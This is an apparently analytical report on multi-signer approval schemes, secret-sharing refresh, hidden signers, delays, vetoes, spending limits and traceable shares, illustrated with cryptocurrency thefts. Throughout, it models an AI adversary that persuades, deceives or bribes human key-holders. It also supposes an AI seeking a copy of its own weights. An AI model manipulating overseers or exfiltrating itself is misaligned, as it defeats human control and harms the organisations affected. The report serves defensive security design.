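A threshold treats every group of the same size alike. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three signers who share an office count the same as three who have never met. Cryptographers have a more precise alternative, the adversary structure, which lists every group of participants that an adversary might capture together. Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer applied the idea to joint computation in 1997, according to *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, which they wrote with Fitzi. The idea builds on earlier work on secret sharing that listed the groups allowed to recover a secret.

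Suppose that three of the five officers work for the company and two for an outside trustee. The company fears that somebody could break into either employer's systems and capture all the officers there. It also fears that a con artist could win over any two officers one at a time. The list therefore contains:

- the company's three officers
- the trustee's two officers
- any other pair of officers

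The ordinary 3-of-5 rule fails this test because the first group is a quorum. One fix is to require that the three approvals include at least one from each employer. No group on the list can then approve a payment, although this rules out only one of the ten possible three-signer combinations.

To compare this rule with others, suppose each employer has a 1% chance of a break-in that captures all its officers. Each officer also has a 4% chance of being captured individually and a 5% chance of being unavailable when the company needs a signature. All these events are independent.

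| Rule | Chance of capture | Chance that absences block a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Any three, with at least one from each employer | 0.25% | 0.33% |
| Any four of five | 0.09% | 2.3% |
| Two from each employer | 0.02% | 10% |

The second rule cuts the risk of capture to about a fifth, and payments still rarely stall. Its main drawback is that the trustee's two officers can now veto any payment by acting together. Software and some signature schemes can enforce such a rule. Brandão and colleagues describe, for example, a multi-signature that is valid only if it contains a signature from each of three groups with different roles.

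#### Why two employers are not enough

The company would also like to keep making payments if all the officers of either employer disappeared. No rule can provide both this and protection from capture. If the trustee's two officers could approve payments without the company's three, an adversary who captured the trustee could approve them too. If they couldn't, the company's three could block every payment.

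The general condition is that no two groups on the list may together include every signer. Adding a third employer meets this condition. With two officers from each of three employers, an ordinary 4-of-6 quorum survives either the capture or the loss of any one employer.

Hirt and Maurer found the same condition for a harder task, in which participants compute a result from private inputs without revealing them. According to Fitzi and colleagues, when the adversary can only read what captured participants know, every such computation is possible if and only if no two groups the adversary could capture include everyone between them. If captured participants can also lie, no three such groups may include everyone. The two-group condition is enough again if participants can broadcast messages reliably and accept a tiny chance of error.

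Fitzi and colleagues also use the list to distinguish participants whose information the adversary can read from those it fully controls. This distinction is useful for a company because a thief who reads an officer's email cannot necessarily sign with the officer's key.

#### The cost of a longer list

Hirt and Tschudi, in *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation*, argue that such lists describe real requirements better than a threshold does, particularly for small groups. But the list grows quickly with the number of participants, and they expect it to contain around a million groups when there are 25. At that size, a protocol might be acceptable if its communication grows in proportion to the list, but useless if it grows with the list's cube. Their own protocols reduce how fast communication grows. An approval rule for five officers avoids this problem because there are only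 32 possible groups to check, including the empty one.

To specify an adversary structure, the designer must list the groups of signers that could be compromised together. If an AI can talk to all five officers, the group of all five may belong on the list. No rule is then safe, because that group contains every quorum. A designer who leaves it off needs evidence that some of the officers would resist.

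### Higher thresholds and unanimity

Raising the threshold doesn't remove any dependence between officers, but it means an adversary must compromise more of them. It also makes the quorum easier to block. The table assumes the officers are independent and that each is unavailable 5% of the time. In the last column, one officer always refuses to sign, either out of malice or because an adversary has won them over.

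| Rule | Capture if p = 0.3 | Capture if p = 0.8 | Blocked by absences | Blocked if one officer always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 16% | 94% | 0.12% | 1.4% |
| 4-of-5 | 3.1% | 74% | 2.3% | 19% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.24% | 33% | 23% | 100% |
| 6-of-9 | 2.5% | 91% | 0.06% | 0.6% |

Requiring every officer to sign gives the best protection from capture, but a legitimate payment then stalls almost one time in four. The company can wait for an officer to return from holiday, but one who refuses on principle or is working for a competitor can block the payment indefinitely.

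Losing a key share can be worse still. Suppose that each officer has a 2% chance per year of losing their share for good, and nobody replaces lost shares. After ten years, a key that needs all five shares has a 64% chance of being unusable, compared with 4.6% for a 3-of-5 key.

Brandão and colleagues point out that a system which tolerates missing components can take some of them down for an audit without interrupting the service. The spare signers in a 3-of-5 rule likewise let a company inspect an officer's phone without stopping payments, which it couldn't do if it required every signer. Brandão and colleagues also note that a threshold scheme may be safer than a single device even if each component is easier to compromise, provided the components are easier to patch.

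A larger group can make a quorum harder both to capture and to block. When p is 0.3, a 6-of-9 quorum is better than a 3-of-5 quorum on both counts. But the company needs nine officers it can trust, and the advantage nearly disappears when p is 0.8.

Companies can reserve unanimity for rare decisions that they can't reverse, such as changing who the signers are. At Drift, two approvals were enough to hand over control of the whole exchange. Waiting a week for the fifth officer is reasonable when a decision is that serious, but it would be too disruptive if every supplier's invoice required it.

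Requiring unanimity still helps against tailored manipulation, as long as at least one officer has a fair chance of resisting. In the bribery models, it also forces a briber to pay every signer. But it makes blocking an action much easier for an AI, which has to persuade only one officer to ask for more time, a request that rarely puts the officer's job at risk.

### Refreshing the shares

A thief can collect shares over several years until they have enough to use the key. In *Proactive secret sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues addressed this by periodically renewing the shares without changing the secret.

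The 2-of-3 example from the start of this report shows how renewal works. The secret was 7, the line was 7 + 3x (mod 11), and Alice, Bob and Carol held 10, 2 and 5. To refresh the shares, they add a second random line that equals 0 at x = 0. If its slope is 4, Alice adds 4, Bob adds 8 and Carol adds 12, which is 1 modulo 11. Their new shares are 3, 10 and 6.

The new line is 7 + 7x, so the secret is still 7 and any two new shares recover it. But Alice's old share no longer works with the new ones, so a thief who combines it (10) with Carol's new share (6) gets 1 instead of 7.

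Alice, Bob and Carol can do this without a dealer. Each chooses a line through zero and sends the others its heights. If they choose slopes of 1, 5 and 9, the total is 15, which is 4 modulo 11. None of them needs to know the total slope or the secret. Brandão and colleagues stress that the holders have to erase their old shares, because a thief who finds two in an old backup can still recover the key.

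In the earlier example of slow theft, a thief had a 77% chance of holding a 3-of-5 quorum after ten years. That chance falls to about 8% if the officers refresh their shares every year, and to about 0.08% if they refresh every month, because shares stolen between different refreshes no longer add up to a quorum.

These figures assume that each refresh also removes the thief from the officer's device, since a thief who is still there can read the new share. A company therefore also has to clean or replace devices, and on a schedule, because some intrusions leave no sign. An adversary may also try to disrupt the refresh by delaying the holders' messages. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, presents a version for networks in which messages can arrive arbitrarily late. This version tolerates some attacks of this kind that earlier ones cannot.

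Refreshing shares does not stop an officer who has changed sides. An officer whom an AI persuaded in March receives a new share in June and signs with it. The same is true of an officer who is taking bribes or still trusts a fake business partner. The adversary never held the share in these cases, so replacing it does not reduce the adversary's influence over the officer.

The equivalent measure for people is to replace the officers. This is convenient because the current holders can issue shares to a different group, even with a different threshold, without changing the public key. But new officers may know the same people and hear the same stories. Drift's change of council delayed its attackers by only a few days. An AI that can maintain many friendships with little effort could also befriend likely successors before the company appoints them.

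### Hiding the signers

An adversary can't tailor an attack to signers it hasn't identified. Engineers have built systems that apply this principle to machines, and those systems show what it would take to hide the identities of human signers.

#### Forty devices among thousands

Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières (2020) designed *SafetyPin*, a system that protects mobile phone backups. A phone encrypts its backup with a strong key, but the owner can remember only a short PIN. Existing services therefore store the key with tamper-resistant devices that release it to anyone who supplies the right PIN and limit the number of guesses. A phone typically uses five such devices, any one of which can recover the key, so a thief needs to break only one.

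In SafetyPin, the phone splits the key into 40 shares, any 20 of which can recover it, and gives them to 40 devices in a data centre that might contain 3,100. It chooses the 40 by feeding the PIN and some public information into a function that produces an apparently random list of devices. The encrypted shares don't reveal which devices can open them. When the owner enters the PIN on a new phone, that phone works out the same list and contacts those devices.

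If the list of devices holding shares of a user's key were public, a thief would need to compromise only 20 of the 40 devices on it. Because the list is secret, SafetyPin can tolerate the compromise of 194 devices, one sixteenth of the total. On average, two or three of those would hold a share of any given user's key. If the thief chose the devices without regard to the PIN, the chance that they hold at least 20 of the 40 shares is about three in 100 trillion.

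A cleverer thief would guess a PIN, work out which devices it points to and compromise 20 of them. With 194 devices, the thief could do this for at least nine of the million six-digit PINs. This fits Dauterman and colleagues' conclusion that compromising devices gives a thief odds not much better than guessing the PIN.

The designers chose one sixteenth because large companies have more than 16 data centres, and smaller ones could share a system spread over 16 secure sites. This diversity of location would let the system survive the capture of a whole site.

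The concealment ends when the phone contacts its devices, because an adversary watching the network can then identify them. SafetyPin does not protect the key if the adversary compromises those devices during the recovery. Afterwards, each device destroys its ability to decrypt that backup, so breaking into the device later reveals nothing. The recovery protocol took 1.01 seconds with the 40-device setup. The protection also requires a fleet 50 to 100 times larger than existing systems need, but 3,100 of the $20 devices used in the experiment would cost only about $62,000.

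#### Machines that speak once

SafetyPin hides devices that wait for one request. In a longer computation, machines must send messages to each other, and each message may reveal its sender. Gentry, Halevi and colleagues developed the "You Only Speak Once" (*YOSO*) model for this problem. Each machine is selected for one role, sends a single message and has no further part in the computation, so an attacker who then identifies it gains nothing by compromising it.

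The next machine's identity also has to stay hidden. If the message were addressed openly, the attacker would learn which machine to target next. *Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup* explains that these protocols therefore use channels that conceal the recipient, even from the sender.

*YOSO* treats assigning the roles as a separate problem, outside its model. *Nested YOSO MPC* (Abraham, Chouatt and colleagues, 2025) describes existing solutions as significantly limited, partly because machines have to broadcast so much data. *SCALES* calls the whole approach "concretely prohibitively expensive" because its components use so many resources, and proposes a more efficient version in which only the servers that do the computation are temporary.

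The pool also has to be hard to join. Brandão and colleagues describe the Sybil attack, in which one adversary pretends to be many participants. If the adversary controls half of the pool, a random draw will often give it a quorum.

#### Could human signers be hidden?

A company could imitate this by training 100 people, drawing five at random after each request arrives, and requiring three of the five to approve. If an adversary has already captured ten of the 100, the chance that the draw includes at least three of them is 0.66%. If the adversary had known the five signers from the start, it would have needed to capture only three people.

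Drawing the five signers at random from a pool of 100 helps against an adversary that has to choose its targets. An AI might approach all 100. If it has an independent 30% chance of winning over each person, its chance of capturing at least three of the five is 16%, the same as if it had known who they were. The draw raises the number of approaches from five to 100, but a tailored email costs only a few cents. Random selection would still help against slow, expensive deceptions that need meetings in person, such as the one at Drift. Approaching 100 people also gives more people a chance to report the attempt.

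Human signers are much harder to hide than machines. A finance director's job is public, and colleagues notice who attends which meetings. Someone also has to draw the signers, notify them and send them the documents, and an adversary who captures that person learns all the names. In SafetyPin, no employee keeps a list of the chosen machines, because each phone works out the list from the PIN. A company could use a cryptographic lottery that tells each person privately whether they have been drawn, but the signers would still have to open the documents somewhere, which could reveal who they are.

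People also take longer to act than devices do. A device is exposed for about a second, while an officer might spend all afternoon studying a large payment and making several phone calls about it. An officer who has signed also remains worth targeting, because the company may draw the same person again next month.

Some signers can't be secret, because outsiders need to know who they are. The crypto officers for the internet's root key come from the wider internet community partly so that the public will trust the ceremonies. Secret officers would be harder to bribe, but the public couldn't check that they were independent. A compromise is to keep the senior officers public and add one or two reviewers whose names only the auditors know. Academic journals similarly hide referees' names from authors but not from editors.

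### Isolating signers while they decide

A company can also cut off the adversary's access to the officers while they decide. The officers might read the request in a closed room, without phones or an AI assistant, and sign or refuse before leaving. The adversary then can't answer their objections, follow up with a better story or tell one officer what another has said.

This removes much of what a manipulator can do, but not all of it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, a fixed message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. The adversary may also have written the documents in the room or spent months befriending the officers before they entered it.

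Isolating officers can make them easier to deceive, because it prevents them from checking what they are told. Suppose a forged invoice would convince an isolated officer half the time, so that the forger captures a 3-of-5 quorum in 50% of attempts. If each officer could telephone the supplier, and the call exposed the fraud in 80% of the cases where the invoice had convinced them, the chance p of deceiving an officer would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The forger would then succeed in only 0.9% of attempts, assuming the calls were independent. Allowing outside contact is better here unless it also gives the adversary enough new ways to reach the officers to raise p back towards 0.5.

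Isolation therefore works best for decisions that need little outside information. At the internet's root key ceremonies, participants mostly check that everyone follows a known procedure. But officers judging whether an emergency is real need to find out what is happening elsewhere. The company could let them make calls from the room but not receive them, and only to numbers it recorded before the request arrived. An AI could still deceive the person who answers, but it would have to know in advance whom the officers were likely to call.

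The company can also hide officers' approvals from each other until all of them have decided, so that an AI can't use one officer's approval to persuade the next. This has almost no downside. Objections should stay visible, because an officer who has spotted a fraud needs to be able to warn the other four before they sign.

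## What still protects once enough signers have been won over?

Delays, outside vetoes and fixed limits can still prevent or shrink a loss after an adversary has won over three of the company's five officers. They work as long as the adversary can't also win over the people who receive the alarm, hold the veto or set the limit. Measures that identify and punish signers afterwards mainly deter bribery and do very little against an adversary that has deceived or persuaded the signers.

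### Delay and the alarm

Under a 3-of-5 rule, an officer who refuses to sign cannot block a payment that three others approve. A delay between approval and payment gives that officer a chance to prevent it by reporting the request, if somebody can stop the payment before it goes out.

Suppose that the adversary has an independent 80% chance of winning over each officer it approaches. It can approach all five at once, or go one at a time and stop when it has three approvals. Its chances of success are as follows (they are illustrative arithmetic and come from no study):

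| Refusing officers whose report arrives in time | All five at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Half | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| All | 0.33 | 0.51 |

In the middle row, each approach ends in an approval with probability 0.8, a silent refusal with probability 0.1 and a report with probability 0.1. An adversary that approaches everyone succeeds if at least three officers approve and nobody reports:

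10 × 0.8³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.1 + 0.8⁵ = 0.58.

An adversary that goes one at a time needs three approvals before the first report, and can afford up to two silent refusals:

0.8³ × (1 + 3 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.70.

If every refusing officer reports, the adversary can't afford a single refusal, so its chances are 0.8⁵ and 0.8³.

Attacking in parallel therefore helps only if the payment goes through before a report can stop it. If the bank pays as soon as the third approval arrives, an AI that contacts all five officers within minutes succeeds 94% of the time, while one that takes weeks gives early refusers time to report and succeeds only 70% of the time. If every payment has to wait a day, the fast attack loses its advantage, and contacting extra officers only adds people who might report it.

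The company can also make the slower attack less attractive by telling all five officers about every pending payment, since officers the adversary has not approached may then query a payment they did not expect. If each is more than 10% likely to do so, the adversary does better to approach all five, and its best chance in the middle row falls from 0.70 to 0.58.

These figures assume that the officers react independently, that any one report stops the payment, and that the adversary has not compromised whoever receives the reports. They also assume that officers who have given way stay silent, which may be too pessimistic, because a deceived officer can discover the trick and a threatened one can go to the police. If each officer who gave way had a one-in-five chance of reporting during the delay, the adversary's best chance in the middle row would fall from 0.70 to 0.36.

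Persuaded people may not change their minds quickly. Mothership (2026) reports that over three to four years, a 75-year-old woman in Singapore sent about S$600,000 to a man who claimed to be Elon Musk and to need help saving his business. The payments ended only when the police restricted her bank account. Victims can also help defeat the checks meant to protect them. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *反诈新法赋予警方限制账户权力 涉案者仍可提款应付日常开支*, a minister told Singapore's parliament that scammers had coached victims on how to answer bank staff.

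#### How long a delay has to be

The delay must be longer than it takes to respond to an alarm. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied emergency powers in cryptocurrency systems, including 52 verified cases of their use. Small groups of key-holders typically contained an incident in about 30 minutes, while councils took 60 to 90 minutes and full votes took days or weeks. Drift, which had no effective delay, reportedly lost its money in 12 minutes, so even a small group's typical response would have been too late.

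A one-day delay would give key-holders or a council enough time to act, but only if somebody noticed the problem. Nobody noticed the Ronin theft for six days.

Many systems that control large sums impose no delay before carrying out a decision. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a body whose members vote on how to run programs on a public ledger, usually with voting power proportional to the tokens they hold. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 DAOs in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. Of the 24 that vote directly on the ledger, nine imposed no delay, and the others waited between one and three days.

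An officer's alarm should probably extend the delay rather than cancel the payment. If an alarm cancelled the payment, every officer would have a veto, and a single compromised officer could block the company's business with false alarms.

### Vetoes held by outsiders

A company can let someone outside the quorum stop a payment that the officers have approved. DAOs are a useful test of this safeguard because anyone can buy tokens, so an attacker may be able to gain a majority without deceiving or corrupting any member.

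Pahari and colleagues classified ten attacks of this kind, five of which failed. In each failed attack, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify the vote. Among the five successes, they name only one DAO with a vetoer, Yuan Finance, and its vetoer did not cancel the proposal. If the other four had no such safeguard, five of the six attacks on DAOs with one failed, and all four attacks on DAOs without one succeeded. That is encouraging, but there are only ten cases, and attackers may have picked targets that differed in other ways.

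The attack on Compound, a lending service, shows why a last check can be valuable. In July 2024, after two failed proposals, the attackers passed a third by fewer than 50,000 votes. Other members probably expected it to fail too. The attackers cast 82% of the votes in favour during the last 34 minutes, leaving opponents little time to respond. Compound had no vetoer then, but Pahari and colleagues report that it appointed one afterwards.

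#### Why a veto is weaker than another approval

If a payment needs an outsider's approval, the adversary has to obtain it. If the outsider only has a veto, the payment goes ahead unless they object, so the adversary could persuade them not to or act while they are on holiday. The advantage of a veto is that an absent outsider doesn't hold up legitimate payments.

A veto also adds little if the outsider is as easy to win over as the officers. With p = 0.8 for everyone, one independent vetoer reduces the adversary's chance from 0.94 to 0.75. A vetoer whom the adversary can neutralize only 10% of the time reduces it to 0.09. The company might achieve this by choosing someone with no contact with the officers, or by keeping the vetoer's name confidential, as it could for some signers.

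#### Who controls the veto?

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives readable names to cryptocurrency addresses, has one of the most carefully specified vetoes. A successful proposal waits two days, during which any five of the eight Security Council members can cancel it (ENS, 2026). The council's new contract lets them only cancel the proposal, not rewrite it or move money. A written mandate restricts them to emergencies such as fraud or vote-buying, and their power expires after two years unless the DAO extends it.

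If an adversary captured five members, it could block proposals but could not steal anything with the council's power. To disable the veto, it needs to keep only four members from signing. Under the previous 4-of-8 rule these numbers were the other way round. Suppose that an adversary has an independent 30% chance of capturing each member:

| Rule for cancelling a proposal | Chance the adversary can misuse the veto | Chance the adversary can disable it |
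|---|---|---|
| 4-of-8 | 19% | 5.8% |
| 5-of-8 | 5.8% | 19% |

The new rule protects the DAO better from an overbearing council but less well from an attacker who has already won a vote. I would have kept the lower threshold, because members can resubmit a wrongly cancelled proposal but may not be able to recover stolen money.

An adversary may also be able to choose the vetoers instead of corrupting them. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* reports that ENS co-founder Nick Johnson, who controlled an estimated half of the tokens assigned for voting, voted against an earlier renewal of the council, and the renewal then failed. He said he supported a renewal but objected to the proposed members. He later wrote the proposal that installed the new council, and he has a seat on it.

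Nothing suggests that Johnson was attacking ENS, and The Defiant notes that the new council also includes a sharp critic of recent moves to concentrate power. But an attacker with half the votes would have the same influence over who held the veto. So a company should not let its five officers appoint the person who can overrule them.

#### Misuse, and vetoes held by customers

At Venus, another DAO, the vetoer cancelled a proposal to take control of the treasury after a majority of the votes cast had supported it. That probably saved the treasury, but a vetoer could also cancel a majority's legitimate decision. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, suggests that making vetoes expensive might discourage misuse. It also describes a milder version that only prolongs the vote, giving opponents more time to organize.

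Lido, a service that pools customers' cryptocurrency and pays them a return, gives those customers a veto. Decisions normally take effect after three days. According to Lido's *Dual Governance 101*, that wait starts to grow once customers holding 1% of the deposits lock up their tokens in protest. At 10%, the decision can't take effect until the objectors have had a chance to withdraw their money. Lido says protests can block decisions for 5 to 45 days.

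An adversary would find it hard to win over so many customers individually, but if they all relied on the same false description of a decision, perhaps none of them would object. A troublemaker with 1% of the deposits could also delay a sensible decision.

#### Overruling somebody who wants to pay

Singapore's police have a similar power to stop payments that people have been persuaded to make. TRT World's *Singapore anti-scam law lets police freeze bank accounts* explains that they may order banks to stop a person's transfers if there is compelling evidence that the person is about to pay a scammer, even willingly. A minister said the aim was to gain time to convince the victim that it is a scam, including with the family's help. An order lasts 30 days, and the police can renew it up to five times, for a total of 180 days.

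The police rarely use this power. They had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Such an order does not depend on the victim's judgment, but somebody else has to notice the scam first, which took years in the case of the false Elon Musk.

An opposition member called the law a significant intrusion into private transactions. In September 2026, when parliament debated a broader power to disable accounts, members raised concerns about the risk to innocent customers, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info*. Customers can appeal, but their accounts stay disabled until the police decide.

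### Limits that no quorum can exceed

A fixed limit protects the company even if the adversary has won over every officer. Suppose the company keeps $50 million in its account and the bank pays out at most $2 million a day, whoever signs. An adversary that controls a quorum would need 25 days to empty the account. If somebody noticed the theft after six days, as at Ronin, the company would lose at most $12 million. The limit has to apply to each day's total, or the adversary could split one large payment into many small ones.

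An AI company could similarly limit how fast data leaves its building. If its model weights take up one terabyte and the network connection lets out only ten gigabytes a day, copying the weights over that connection takes 100 days. That limit doesn't stop somebody from carrying the weights out on a disk, so each route needs its own limit.

The strongest protection is a system that can't perform the dangerous action at all. For example, a device might be able to sign payments but have no command for exporting its key, so no combination of the officers' keys could authorize an export. *SoK* makes the related point that DAOs face a much narrower range of attacks if they control only a few settings.

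Software can also enforce more complicated limits. Elem and Talmon describe the Credible Layer, a system in which a program's owners write down outcomes that must never happen. One rule forbids a healthy loan account from becoming eligible for forced sale in a single transaction. The computer that orders the network's transactions first simulates each one and discards any that would break a rule, even if all its signatures are valid.

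The rules still have to cover the right cases, and an adversary may look for a gap. In November 2025 Sonic Labs froze a suspected thief's account within two hours of an attack. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the thief used signed permissions to move money through another account, and 78.5% of the funds were lost. An adversary could also target the operator of the computer that enforces the rules.

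#### Who may change the limit?

If the same three officers can raise the daily limit, an adversary who controls them will raise it first. But if nobody can change the limit, the company can't respond to circumstances the designers didn't foresee.

The exchange Balancer ran into this second problem. Its designers had let its managers pause certain pools of money only for a fixed period, so that customers would eventually not have to trust anyone. When thieves attacked in November 2025, that period had expired for some pools, and the managers could not stop the theft. They did pause newer pools, according to Elem and Talmon.

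A third option is to let a different group change the limit. *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, a rejected ENS proposal by avsa.eth, would have let the DAO vote to extend the council's term but would not have let the council extend it. This prevents captured vetoers from keeping their power forever, but an attacker who wants to remove the veto only has to block its renewal and wait for it to expire.

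I think the best rule for a company is to make limits easy to tighten and slow to loosen. For example, any one officer might be able to lower the daily limit immediately, while raising it would need all five officers, an outsider's approval and a month's wait. An adversary could still disrupt payments by lowering the limit, but could not quickly raise it to take more money. The month also gives people outside the company time to object.

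StakeWise, a cryptocurrency service, faced a similar choice after it recovered $20.7 million from the Balancer thief. Its emergency group had used a special power to destroy tokens in the thief's wallet and issue replacements to an account that the DAO controlled. Anyone who gained control of that group might have been able to take a customer's tokens the same way. StakeWise's team then started a vote to give up the power. Doing so would also leave StakeWise less able to respond to another theft.

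### Independent displays

An independent display shows an officer what a transaction will do without relying on the software that prepared it. A second device, from a different supplier, could read the raw transaction and show that it sends $40 million to an account the company has never paid. At Bybit, where one website misled every signer, such a device might have exposed the fraud.

Suppose a false website would fool all five officers, but each also checks the payment on a separate device and independently catches the fraud 80% of the time. The chance that at least three officers approve falls from 100% to 5.8%. If all five check before the payment goes out and any officer who spots the fraud can stop it, the chance that the payment goes through is 0.03%. These gains disappear if all five devices use the same faulty software to interpret the transaction.

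The display also has to show what the system will eventually do. In 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal to Tornado Cash, a service for private cryptocurrency payments. According to ENS, the proposal's code looked legitimate when members reviewed it, but its behaviour changed after the vote and let the attacker take control. An accurate display of the original code would not have prevented this, so before running a proposal, the system should check that it exactly matches what the signers approved.

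Even a signing device with a perfect display cannot protect against persuasion. An officer who believes that an emergency justifies a secret payment will see the correct amount and recipient on the screen and approve it. Many scams work this way. The Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) reports that victims made the transfers themselves in 81.8% of cases. In most of these, the scammers had manipulated the victim into paying rather than taken over the account. Victims were usually deceived about the reason for the payment, which no signing device can check.

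An outside warning may help more than a better screen, because it can lead people to doubt the reason they were given. In 2025 the Singapore Police Force sent more than 32,800 text alerts to over 26,000 victims, but those figures do not show how many stopped paying.

### Tracing signers who sell their shares

Signatures that identify the approving officers make bribery more expensive, but they are less useful after a theft or deception, when the officer they identify is a victim. A signature is therefore evidence of whose key was used, and investigators should still ask who used it and why.

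An officer can also sell a key share without signing anything. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2022) describes a hypothetical share-holder, Bob, who answers an advertisement and submits his share through a cryptographic scheme that protects him from being caught. Traceable secret sharing is meant to make such a sale risky by producing evidence against him that would hold up in court.

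Hoffmann (2024) explains the usual model, which Boneh, Partap and Rotem proposed in 2024. Suppose two officers sell their shares of a 3-of-5 key inside a program called a reconstruction box. A buyer who supplies one more share gets the secret. Investigators who obtain the box can find out whose shares are inside without reading its code, by feeding it shares of their choice and studying its outputs.

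Researchers are still working out how reliable such tracing can be. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) showed that it is easy to build boxes that escape the tracing guarantees of all earlier schemes. It proposed stronger definitions and schemes that meet them, including for rules more complicated than a simple threshold. *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) also extended tracing to such rules. But *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proved an impossibility result for boxes that can store earlier queries. This gap is serious because a seller who expects an investigation has good reason to build a box with memory.

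Tracing also does not extend to the case that matters most here, when enough signers collude to meet the threshold. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) covers only smaller groups, because a group that meets the threshold can recover the secret and sell it directly, which leaves investigators no box to test.

### Making colluders inform on each other

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) addresses collusion by a full quorum. In its scheme, whenever enough share-holders collude to recover the secret, at least one of them obtains proof that another took part. That person can send the proof to a judge, such as a program that holds everyone's deposits and confiscates the guilty party's. The scheme also guarantees that nobody can frame an honest share-holder.

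In a simpler design, the dealer would sign every share, and anyone who held somebody else's signed share could prove that it had leaked. But colluders could remove the signatures, or use a protocol that computes the secret jointly while keeping each person's share hidden from the others. Dziembowski and colleagues therefore make recovery depend on a huge number of hash calculations, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. One machine can do these quickly, but the researchers assume that a joint protocol cannot, so somebody has to do the work on a single machine, which produces the evidence.

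This makes colluders afraid of each other, but it fails if one adversary holds enough shares alone. Dziembowski and colleagues say that security is then impossible because the adversary has no partner who could inform on it. According to a news item from the IACR (2025), the main association of cryptography researchers, the guarantee also requires that no large group of share-holders trust each other.

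An AI that persuaded three officers to send it their shares would be such a single adversary. If it bribed them to work together instead, one of them might still inform on the others. The scheme doesn't cover officers who approve a fraudulent payment through the normal procedure, because they never recover a secret illegally.

#### Rewards and counter-threats

A reward can give colluders another reason to inform, but they may have an enforceable agreement to punish informers. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no scheme is unconditionally secure against such agreements, even if informers can stay anonymous and identify everyone involved.

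They also offer a partial solution. Their scheme requires only a small deposit from each participant and can withstand colluders whose own deposit is up to roughly that amount multiplied by the threshold. With a threshold of three, deposits of $10,000 could protect against an agreement backed by about $30,000. An adversary with far more money could presumably still buy silence.

Rewards can also attract false reports. *Proof of Diligence* (2024), which concerns systems that check computations for blockchains, requires informers to put down a deposit, which they lose if they are wrong. That works well when a computer can verify the answer, but it would be a mistake for a company's officers. Suppose an officer thinks a payment has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, and the reward and the deposit are both $1,000. The officer would lose $400 on average by reporting it. The company would much rather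 have the report, so it should pay for useful warnings and not penalize honest mistakes.

### Does punishment matter when the harm is permanent?

Punishment can't undo permanent harm, so it protects mainly by deterring signers beforehand, which requires the expected penalty to exceed what they could gain. In *When One Leak Pays Forever*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied committees that jointly hold a key for decrypting transactions. If enough members sell the use of that key, the buyer may profit for years. In their model, members are deterred if and only if the penalty for each possible group of colluders covers the largest total value one leak can reach, after discounting future gains.

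For example, suppose a leaked key earns the colluders $100,000 a month, and they value a dollar next month at 99 cents today. If the key works forever, the leak is worth $10 million, so three colluding officers would each have to forfeit about $3.3 million. If the company replaces the key every month, the leak is worth only $100,000, and a penalty of about $33,000 each is enough. If investigators catch only half of all colluders, the penalties have to be twice as large.

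Few officers could put up $3.3 million, and a copied AI model might be worth far more than that to a thief. The company can't replace stolen weights as it would replace a key, so punishment alone is unlikely to deter a briber who is willing to pay enough. Punishment also can't deter an officer who doesn't know anything is wrong, and a persuaded officer may think the cause is worth going to prison for. An AI that wanted a copy of its own weights might lose nothing if its human helpers were punished.

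Some losses that look permanent can be reversed. After thieves took $220 million from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, the computers that run the Sui network froze $162 million of it, and holders of 90.9% of the voting stake then approved its recovery. This was possible because the stolen money was still on a ledger that others controlled, so a similar vote could not recall a copied model or a launched missile.

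A company that identifies captured signers can remove them before the next attack as well as punish them. Radiant's council paused the service just under two hours after the theft began, and the compromised signers were off the quorum about four and a half hours later. These steps prevented the thieves from using the same approvals again but did not recover the $50 million.

The table gives my assessment of how much each measure helps once an adversary can obtain three of the five approvals:

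| Measure | Theft of keys | Deception | Persuasion | Bribery | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, with notice to every signer | Strong, if somebody reads the notice | Strong, if somebody discovers the lie in time | Weak, unless somebody refuses and reports | Partial, if somebody refuses and reports | Partial, if victims can report safely |
| Outside veto | Strong, if the vetoer is paying attention | Strong, unless the same lie fools the vetoer | Partial, if the adversary can't reach the vetoer | Partial, if the vetoer is harder to bribe | Partial, if the vetoer is harder to threaten |
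| Fixed limits | Strong, up to the limit | Strong, up to the limit | Strong, up to the limit | Strong, up to the limit | Strong, up to the limit |
| Independent display | None | Strong, if the lie is about the transaction itself | None | None | None |
| Signatures that identify signers | Weak, since they identify the victim | Weak, since they identify the victim | Weak | Partial, if the penalty is large enough | Weak, and they may help the blackmailer |
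| Traceable shares | Weak, since they identify the victim | Weak | Weak | Partial, but only below the threshold | Weak |
| Rewards for reporting | None | Weak | Weak | Partial, unless colluders can punish informers | Weak, unless the company can protect the victim |
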